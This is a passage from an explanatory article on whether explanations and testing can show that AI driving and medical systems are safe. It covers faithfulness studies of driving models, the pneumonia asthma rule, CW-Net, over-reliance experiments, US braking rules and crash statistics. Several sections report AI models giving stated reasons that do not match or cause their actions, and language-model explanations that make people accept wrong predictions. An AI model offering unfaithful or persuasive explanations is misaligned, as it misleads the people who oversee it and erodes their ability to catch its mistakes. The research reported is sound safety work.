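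In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the definition and still calculate the values quickly. In 2025, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé proposed a repair in *The Explanation Game*. Their score replaces the average output for each set of features with 1 if the set guarantees the output and 0 if it does not, then divides the credit as before. In the first braking case, darkness and the radar get ½ each and the camera gets 0.

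Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring agreement from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the smaller datasets. The comparison also takes their own score as the standard, so it shows that the two methods disagree but not which is more useful.

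### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some recent end-to-end driving models, called vision-language-action models, generate a reason for their next manoeuvre before they produce a path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, generates one sentence and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The sentence may be wrong about the scene or describe a manoeuvre the car does not make. It may also match the manoeuvre without having caused it.

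Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand. A third were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the planned path, so 74 of the 150 were both reliable and matched by the path. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

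A stated reason that matches the car's path may still be unfaithful, because the network can plan the path through one process and produce a suitable sentence through another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore define faithfulness by intervention, so that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning must make the car turn right. They also compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the path even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse.

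In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out such interventions on recordings of real driving. They rewrote the decision in each model's reason or deleted the reason, and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. The table gives each shift as a percentage of the shift from blanking the cameras, and shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, that the reason stated.

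| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after deleting the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | under 1% |

AutoVLA's reasons match its paths best, but its paths depend least on the content of those reasons. The presence of text affects its paths more than the text's meaning does. The low match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to the method, which uses only the endpoint of each path. For example, a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues judged paths in the context of the road and found far fewer mismatches.

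Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed a stationary obstacle in Alpamayo 1.5's lane in a simulator, and 58% of the model's planned paths ran into it. The network had registered the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell from its internal activity, almost without error, whether one was there. But the planned speed mostly followed the car's recent speed. In real driving clips, removing the record of past motion changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, while swapping the written reason had the smallest effect of any change they tried.

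In another simulation, the car ahead stopped. Alpamayo 1.5 hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes where braking was needed to avoid a collision. When the researchers steered the planning process with the stopped car's exact position, without retraining the network, there were no collisions. The network could evidently plan a safe stop, but what it had detected had too little influence on the plan. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained for the purpose. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, but removing data on the vehicle's own motion and route lowered them greatly.

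Evidence from Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, points partly the other way. When they inserted a reason to brake for a nonexistent car on an empty simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They then added an obstacle and inserted a statement that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, though it had always stopped without the false statement. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the statement had no effect. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real images, so the simulator probably weakened its vision and made the words more influential. The most likely explanation for all these results is that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons do affect its driving, but mainly when the visual evidence is weak.

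Another model, ORION, gave reasons that agreed with its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did, but this agreement was misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of a reason that had made ORION plan a shorter path, the shuffled text had the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. They also point out that designers face a dilemma, because a false reason can cause a crash if reasons control the car, but reasons that don't control the car fail to explain what it did.

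### What explanations can still do

Defenders of post hoc methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being fully faithful, because it can suggest what to test. Kumar describes an earlier case in which SHAP values revealed that a model of earthquake damage, about 84% accurate, sometimes predicted less risk from stronger shaking. SHAP could not show how widespread the fault was, but it helped engineers decide where to look. A mismatch between a model's written reason and its chosen path can also serve as a warning. When Yu and colleagues looked only at reliable reasons, 27% of the paths that did not match the reason were unsafe, against 3% of those that did. Because some matching paths were unsafe, checking for mismatches cannot replace checking the path directly.

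A formal abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's output, such as darkness and the missing radar detection in the braking example. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to find one with a neural-network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network. The search starts with all the features fixed. It then frees each feature in turn, and the verifier checks whether the output could change. If it could, the search fixes that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free.

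For an image, the proof normally covers only changes to the free pixels up to a set amount, not every possible scene. The many verifier runs also take a lot of computation. *FAME* (2026) produced approximate explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. Exact methods could not handle that network. Where verification is too slow, Létoffé and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of inputs, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

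An interpretable model avoids the problem because people read the same model that produces the output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, which changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's parameters. This is encouraging but shows only that the maps depend on the network.

### When an explanation counts as safety evidence

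To count as safety evidence, an explanation has to support a specific claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a detector responds to pedestrians and not to the stripes of a marked crossing, a saliency map should do more than highlight the pedestrians. It should also change when engineers randomise the network's weights, and correctly predict what happens when they alter the scene. The detection should remain when they remove the stripes and disappear when they remove the pedestrian. These predictions need to hold in new scenes from across the operational design domain, with a stated error rate. If a model gives written reasons for braking, engineers would also have to change the reason and show that the braking changes to match.

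Engineers also need to know how often the explanation method finds faults that are present. They could train some detectors to rely on stripes, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the faulty ones the method identifies. Suppose one detector in ten has the fault, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 95% of faulty detectors, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches only 25%, the chance falls only to nearly 8%.

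## Do explanations help people prevent accidents?

An explanation can prevent an accident only if someone uses it to spot a problem in time to act. Engineers have the best chance, because they can study a model for months before anyone's safety depends on it.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

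Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home people whose low death rate depended on being in hospital. More testing on similar records would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule improved the model's measured accuracy.

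The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one number.

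Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms, the same type as an EBM, on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the better of two opaque models they tried. Its graphs again showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. A doctor can remove such a term or redraw its graph without retraining the model. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s researchers had not known about two other dangerous patterns, the one for chest pain and a similar one for heart disease, because their readable system had learned no rules about either.

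Even a perfectly readable model doesn't show why a pattern exists. A graph that shows lower risk for patients with chest pain would look the same whether they got faster treatment or had a milder form of the disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected faster treatment but wanted further investigation before changing the model. The asthma case is still good evidence that an explanation can reveal a fault that raises a model's score on ordinary tests, although nobody measured how many deaths the discovery prevented.

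### Explanations in a safety case

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) worked out where explanations fit in a safety case. Their example is a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes more discomfort and a higher risk of pneumonia. The network reached an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the best interpretable model, so Jia and colleagues chose the network and used post hoc explanations to support three claims about it.

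Jia and colleagues claimed that they had trained their model on suitable data. They trained one version with patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two versions gave different predictions. The version trained with those patients wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one test case would change if a particular training case counted slightly more. Of the 15 training cases that did most to worsen the prediction, three were patients who had needed the tube again, and they left all such patients out of the final training data. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single test patient, and three out of 15 is only notable if such patients are rare in the training data.

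The second claim was that the network relies on medically sensible factors. Averaged over all the data, the most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's mode, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. This agreed with clinicians' expectations and a published checklist. The third claim was that small changes in the inputs do not easily reverse the output. For one patient, a counterfactual method had to change at least five of the 25 inputs to reverse it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a result from one patient cannot establish this claim for the whole model.

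Jia and colleagues also describe the limits of explanations. They see no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly, which developers have to do through ordinary software engineering. Developers also have to measure error rates by testing, and clinicians have to judge whether what the model does is medically right. Engineers need to produce the explanations again whenever they update the model. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but not enough to assure safety, and that a model like theirs would often need clinical trials as well.

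Explanations seem to be better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. When one suggests a fault, engineers can confirm it by changing the data or the scene and rerunning the model. A sensible explanation may mean that the model is sound, but it may also misrepresent how the model works, or average over many patients and hide a fault that affects only a few. For example, the ventilator model's list of important inputs could look just as reassuring if the network were wrong about everyone with a rare lung disease.

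### CW-Net: concepts inside a driving planner

Kenny and his co-workers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have tested explanations in a real car. Their preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), first described their method, CW-Net, and *Nature* published the final paper in September 2026. Motional supplied the car, and its chief executive and several of its engineers are co-authors. The company has kept the model weights, the videos and the data behind the concept scores private, so outsiders cannot check those results directly.

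Motional's planner receives a list of nearby objects from the perception system and generates 146 candidate paths. For each path, the network produces z, a set of numbers that summarises the scene and the path together. A final layer R turns z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces that layer with two new parts:

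original score = R(z)

CW-Net score = R′(C(z))

C turns z into scores for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R′ then scores the path using only the concept scores. These therefore determine which path R′ scores highest, unlike the written reasons that some driving models generate alongside their plans. The researchers left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new parts to label scenes correctly and choose the same paths as the original planner. A dashboard shows the concept scores as percentages while the car drives.

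In simulation on nuPlan, CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner. In the preprint, their results differ by less than 1% on all but two measures, where CW-Net was slightly more than 1% better. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an article on Motional's website, also gives a difference of less than 1% for the published study. But the original planner was an early experimental one with known gaps. When starting from a standstill, both it and CW-Net avoided at-fault collisions in only about 80% of scenes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a planner good enough for public roads would lose as little performance if it were modified in the same way.

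The concept scores were poor. On data held back from training, the preprint reports an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77%. For "approaching stopped vehicle", precision was 20%, so four out of five detections were false. For pedestrians it was 3%, and for cyclists it rounded to zero. The planner still drove as well as before, which would be very unlikely if the scores contained only these unreliable labels. They probably also carry other information about each path, which R′ learned to use. If so, the dashboard shows the numbers that determined the choice, but some of their names are misleading.

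### The traffic cone and the cyclist

On a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The dashboard's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same concept scores, which ruled out the driver's explanation. This did not prove that the car was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, but the score for that concept also tended to rise before the car slowed in other tests.

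In another test, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area, and the driver thought the area was the reason. The dashboard gave nearby parked cars as the reason, and once the driver had moved the car away from them, it set off again. This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept scores were computed alongside the original planner and did not affect its choice. That design does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, so the evidence for it here comes from the driver's experiment.

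The cyclist test matters most for safety. The car stopped for the cyclist every time, so it would have looked safe to anyone watching from outside. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and, in a second round of tests, switched on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and rule-based backup systems overrode it and stopped the car. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News) describes the backup as an emergency braking procedure that engaged when the car got too close.

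The explanation made the driver more cautious, but the backup braking prevented the collision. An engineer could also have found the fault by checking whether the planner's list of inputs included cyclists. The low score alone was ambiguous, because a concept classifier that is bad at recognising cyclists would give low scores even if the planner handled them well.

The researchers left out a fourth episode that shows a limit of the method. The car braked for no visible reason, and "approaching stopped vehicle" was active again. This time the cause was a failure in the part of the system that generates candidate paths. CW-Net explains how the planner ranks candidate paths, so it can't explain why a suitable one was missing.

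To test whether the explanations would help people other than the safety driver, the researchers in the preprint showed videos of the test situations to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and the rest saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. All participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.4 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.5 without it. However, participants may have rejected the driver's explanation simply because they had just read another one. The study originally included a video of the fourth episode too. CW-Net's explanation also significantly reduced agreement with the driver in that case, even though the concept it named had not caused the braking.

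The *Nature* version reports different user studies, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events. Prediction is a better measure than agreement with a mistaken belief, because a person who can predict a mistake may be able to prevent it. However, the user studies took place online, the self-driving tests took place on a private track, and people drove the car manually when it recorded data on public roads, so none of this shows whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

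### How much time a supervisor has

The stopping-distance formula shows why an explanation cannot help during emergency braking. Rearranged, it gives the longest delay the car can afford when an obstacle is a distance D ahead:

t = D/v − v/(2b)

D/v is the time to collision at the current speed, and v/(2b) is the minimum time to collision at which hard braking can still stop the car. At 50 km/h, with hard braking at 8 m/s², that minimum is 0.87 seconds. A time to collision of 1.5 seconds therefore leaves 0.63 seconds to spare, and the brakes need some of that to take effect. If a child is standing 15 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.08 seconds and the spare time is 0.21 seconds. If the driver needs two seconds to notice a message, read it and press the brake, the car would hit the child at full speed almost a second before the driver pressed the brake.

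Even an earlier warning leaves a driver little time to read an explanation. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a warning four seconds before a collision leaves 2.8 seconds to spare. A driver who spent two seconds reading would have 0.8 seconds left to decide, move a foot to the pedal and wait for the brakes to engage. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret CW-Net's percentages, and that the researchers warn against distracting displays in production cars.

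Explanations can help a driver choose a safer speed rather than react faster. The safety driver in the cyclist test had seen the low score on several runs and could choose a lower speed before the next one. With half a second of delay, a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. That reduction is far greater than a driver could gain by reading a message faster. But the driver must have learned about the weakness in advance, and the next dangerous situation must resemble the earlier ones.

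In slower kinds of supervision, people have time to consider each output. The ventilator model predicts an hour ahead, so a clinician who doubts its prediction can examine the patient, check the inputs that most influenced it and ask a colleague. Jia and colleagues also suggest showing clinicians counterfactuals. For one patient, these included lower airway pressure and a successful trial of breathing without help, which might prompt a clinician to consider what to do next. Nobody had used the model on real patients when they suggested this.

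### Explanations and over-reliance

Even with plenty of time, a supervisor has to tell good advice from bad. Following an AI system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. In principle, an explanation should reduce over-reliance by revealing weak reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

The average benefit of explanations seems to be small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. People performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference, which suggests that switching from one popular method to another will not make explanations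 much more useful.

An average for performance can hide the difference that matters most for safety. In an experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports, participants received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

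The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not. If the AI were right nine times in ten, explanations would lead to about four more good decisions per hundred at these rates, all because people would accept correct advice more often. Explanations would not help a supervisor catch the AI's mistakes, and participants in both groups missed about six mistakes in ten.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on AI predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

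A small average effect may also result from opposite effects on different people. In Cau and Spano (2025), when an AI system was wrong and had low confidence in its answer, explanations of single outputs reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking less) but increased it among people with a high need. This is surprising because people who enjoy thinking hard might be expected to examine explanations more critically. A company that tests a display only on its own engineers could therefore get a misleading result if they differ from its users in need for cognition.

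These experiments are consistent with the pneumonia and traffic-cone cases, where people could check the explanation against something other than the model. The doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous, and the researchers could remove the cone and drive past again. A supervisor who sees only the AI's answer and a fluent argument for it has no such check, and may have little reason to doubt a wrong answer.

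### What passengers feel

Passengers in a fully automated car usually can't prevent an accident, but explanations may affect how safe they feel. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator for three rides of about four minutes each. A voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting. On one ride the announcements were vague, calling cars and bicycles alike "vehicles", which hid any errors in perception. On the other two they were detailed and included mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Participants gave these average ratings on seven-point scales:

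| Announcements | Number wrong | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the announcements were wrong than on either of the other rides. Their ratings of how safe they felt were almost the same with vague announcements as with accurate, detailed ones, and the difference was not significant. These ratings do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe.

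The passengers' anxiety was reasonable, since a car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists might make a worse mistake later. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decisions. The ratings are poor evidence about safety, though, because the driving was safe on all three rides. A manufacturer that chose its announcements by how calm passengers felt could use vague ones to hide serious perception errors that a safety driver or engineer would need to know about.

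## How much can testing show about safety?

Engineers can test a braking system without understanding the model inside it. They put the system in a situation and record what it does. How much a pass shows about safety depends on how many situations they try, how they choose them, and how closely those situations resemble real traffic.

### Kinds of test

On a test track, engineers drive a real car towards a dummy or a soft imitation car. This tests the sensors, the network and the brakes together, but it is slow, and a dummy is a rough copy of a person. In simulation, a computer generates the scene, so engineers can run thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but any fault in the simulated images or road users can distort the results.

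A scenario suite is a fixed list of situations that engineers run on a track or in a simulator. It makes different systems and software versions easy to compare, but developers who know the list can tune a system to pass it. In a search for failures, a program instead varies the scene, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats until the car crashes. Bennaceur and colleagues used a search of this general kind to find the braking failures involving children.

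In *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, Utesch, Brandies and colleagues describe two ways to test on public roads. In shadowing, the system runs in a car that a person drives, and engineers compare what it would have done with what the driver did. Shadowing is safe but, like replaying a recorded drive, it never exposes the system to the results of its own actions. In supervised driving, the system controls the car and a person is ready to take over.

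Utesch and colleagues compare supervised driving to the practical test for new drivers. The analogy is only partial, because an examiner can assume that a learner who stops for one parked lorry will stop for another, whereas a network may process two scenes very differently even if they look identical to a person.

### The US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) is a pass-or-fail test for automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks in the United States. Its text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the car to warn the driver and then brake without touching the target in these situations:

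| Target | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 | Day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | Day and dark |
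| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 | Day and dark |

The first two targets also have tests at 70–100 km/h, in which a robot presses the brake pedal moderately about a second after the warning. In two further tests for false activations, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and then between two parked cars. It must not brake noticeably in either test.

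The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule does not require an explanation of the model. It lets manufacturers decide when and how hard the car brakes, as long as the car avoids contact. A carmaker could pass with a neural network that nobody understands or with a few lines of readable code.

The child test shows how demanding the rule is. The dummy walks at 5 km/h and comes into view about 2.2 metres from the centre of the car's path, which it reaches roughly 1.6 seconds later. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time and needs 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², which leaves about 0.7 seconds to recognise the child and engage the brakes. A carmakers' association estimates from its own simulation that only 0.35 seconds are available in one such test, according to NHTSA's reply to objections, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking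 Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact with the test dummy at up to 10 km/h. The agency refused because it estimated that this would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year. Carmakers also wanted several attempts at each test, with a pass requiring, for example, five successes out of seven. Under that rule, a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten would pass 97% of the time. NHTSA refused this too, so a single failed run fails the car.

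The test conditions are much less demanding than the test speeds. The road must be dry, straight and almost level, the sensors must be clean, and there must be no rain, fog or low sun ahead. The system must also work at up to 145 km/h when approaching vehicles and 73 km/h when approaching pedestrians, but no test measures how well it works above the speeds in the table and the robot tests.

### Legal status of the rule

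NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127 in May 2024 for most cars built from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving that date to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the public can still comment on the proposal, although the headline of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the delay is final. A lawsuit against the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

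NHTSA wants to delay automatic emergency braking in new cars because 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests. It was more optimistic in 2024, when it pointed to one car that had avoided contact in all but three scenarios, in which it hit a braking car at about 5 km/h or less. It also noted that the share of vehicles that always stopped for a stationary car at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% in a single model year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary.

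IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary commitment to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all the light vehicles they sell in the United States. The delay therefore affects how well the systems must work, not whether cars have them.

### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

The best field evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that links the equipment on 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS doesn't know how far each car travelled, so it compares two groups of cars in the same type of crash. Emergency braking should help a car avoid running into the one in front, but it should make little difference to whether another car hits it from behind. If s is the share of striking cars that have the system and c is the share of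 struck cars that have it, then

reduction in crashes = 1 − [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [c/(1 − c)]

If the system did nothing, s and c would be about equal and the reduction would be zero. The counts in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) give these results for different road surfaces:

| Road surface | Striking cars with the system | Struck cars with the system | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
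| Dry | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |

These figures are probably too high, because cars with the system are newer on average and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons. After adjusting for this and for differences in drivers and roads, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that the system prevents 49% of front-to-rear crashes. The reduction is 55% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 42% for those with a serious or fatal one. A University of Michigan and General Motors study found 57% fewer injury crashes in GM vehicles with the system, according to CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026).

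These are large benefits from systems that few people can explain. They don't show how well the network sees on ice, since ice lengthens any car's stopping distance. PARTS also doesn't know whether drivers had switched the system off, so its effect when it is on may be larger.

The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller. Cars with pedestrian braking had 8.5% fewer crashes that injured them (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). The vehicles date from 2015 to 2023, so the result provides little evidence about cars designed to pass FMVSS 127. But it shows that a pedestrian braking system does not guarantee a large reduction in injuries.

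Equipped cars made up an unusually high share of the cars in crashes with people aged 15 to 19 or over 65, and PARTS could not determine why. Teenagers may step out more suddenly than a test dummy does. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* that standard dummies lack the features of different social groups.

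Field data can also correct a worrying track result. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) describes tests of four popular cars in simulated rain, a condition FMVSS 127 excludes. At 35 mph (56 km/h), the cars hit a stopped vehicle in a third of runs, according to FenderBender's *ADAS features can struggle to 'see' in bad weather*. But in the PARTS counts, the unadjusted reduction in crashes is only modestly smaller in rain (52%) than in clear weather (58%). One possible reason is that much real rain is lighter than AAA's simulated rain.

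### How many miles are enough

Field evidence on emergency braking is plentiful because rear-end crashes are common. Deaths are far rarer. Suppose a self-driving car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without causing any is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than

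r = 3/n

Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is at least as safe takes 3 ÷ (1.2/100,000,000), or 250 million miles, without a death, because a car with a higher death rate would probably have had at least one by then. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a slightly lower human rate and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers, rather than just as good, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

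The same formula applies to track tests. If a car completes 20 runs without touching the dummy, engineers can rule out only failure rates above about 14% in that scenario.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined much stricter targets, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft software. By the rule above, that would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 340,000 years for one machine. They also asked what a clean record predicts. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, then after n miles without a failure the probability of a further m miles without one is

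n/(n + m)

After 250 million miles without a failure, there is only an even chance that the next 250 million will also be free of failures. An engineer could be 95% sure of no failures for only about the next 13 million miles. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how simple the design is or how well similar systems have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence is usually strong enough.

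### Why a software update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Retraining a network may change every number in it, and a change that helps it recognise cyclists may make it worse at recognising children. Suppose a company's cars drive 250 million miles without a death, but use ten software versions for 25 million miles each. If the miles driven with earlier versions don't count, the company can rule out only death rates above 12 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

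Miles driven with the old version usually still provide some evidence about the new one, because most updates change little. But to rely on them, the company needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. It can rerun recorded drives and past failures in simulation, which is good for detecting old faults that have returned but less good for finding new ones.

### Waymo's crash record

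Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They counted Waymo's crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive and for injuries not reported to the police.

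Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. There were so few serious-injury crashes that the 95% confidence interval for their reduction ran from 39% to 99%. By September 2025, the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and about 80% fewer injury crashes overall.

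These differences are too large to be due to chance, and probably too large to be due to errors in the adjustments. They are still weaker evidence than they appear. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car with emergency braking would be harder to beat. The miles come from cities that Waymo chose, and they combine many software versions. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although outsiders can check the crash reports.

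The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that the figures also don't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average only 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, and would have none 22% of the time. That distance is too short for a count of deaths to settle the question.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was displaying both signals, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these violations happened after Waymo told the district it had changed the software.

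In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, having already updated it. The district later reported more cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry. Nobody had reported an injury.

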